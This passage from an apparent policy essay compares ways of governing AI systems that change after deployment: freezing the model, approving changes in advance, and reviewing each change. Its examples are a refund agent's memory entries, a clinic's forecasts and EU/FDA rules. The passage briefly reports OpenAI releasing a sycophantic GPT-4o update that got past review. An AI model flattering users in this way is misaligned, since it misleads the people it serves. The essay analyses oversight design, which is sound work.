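Forbidding learning keeps the safety case matched to the software, because the version in use is the one that was tested. The ban is also easy to enforce for a model file, since an inspector can check that the file has not changed. For a language-model agent, the ban would also have to cover changes to memory, tools and workflow, or the agent could keep changing while its weights stayed the same.

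The main drawback of freezing a component is that it goes out of date. Practitioners in the Finnish interviews regarded this decay as one of the main ways models fail. A ban on learning can also prevent it when people need it, as with a controller meant to adapt to damage in flight. A ban does not end feedback if developers later retrain the model on data that the frozen version helped to create. The clinic's forecasts, for example, oscillated even though each version stayed fixed between rounds.

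Approval in advance allows quick updates and makes developers decide what they will accept before they see the results. OpenAI might have found it harder to release the flattering version of GPT-4o if it had committed beforehand to a limit on sycophancy. But somebody would have had to think of sycophancy, and harmful emergent behaviour is by definition something that nobody specified. A plan can partly avoid this problem by limiting damage instead of listing its causes, as the cap on refunds does. This works less well for harms that are hard to measure. Like a release gate, the plan must also compare each update with a fixed version, in this case the one the regulator originally approved, so that small permitted losses do not add up.

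Assessing each change anew lets people notice problems that no plan covered. This is most valuable for large changes, such as adding a tool or retraining a model that several services share, but it is impractical for small, frequent ones. If a review took an hour, the refund agent's 500 new memory entries a day would keep more than 60 people busy full time. Slow reviews also delay safety fixes and encourage developers to combine many changes in one update, which makes the cause of a failure harder to find. Reviews can also miss problems, as OpenAI's assessment of its April update did.

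The EU and FDA rules combine the last two approaches, with advance approval for planned changes and a new assessment for significant changes outside the plan. This seems the most workable arrangement for software that updates often, provided that developers can tell which changes are within the plan. For the shop, a memory entry that records a customer's delivery address could take effect at once, while one that records a general lesson drawn from customer ratings would wait for a review. An employee cannot sort 500 entries a day carefully, so a program would probably have to do it. That program would be part of the release gate and would need its own tests, because any entry it misclassified as routine would take effect without a review.
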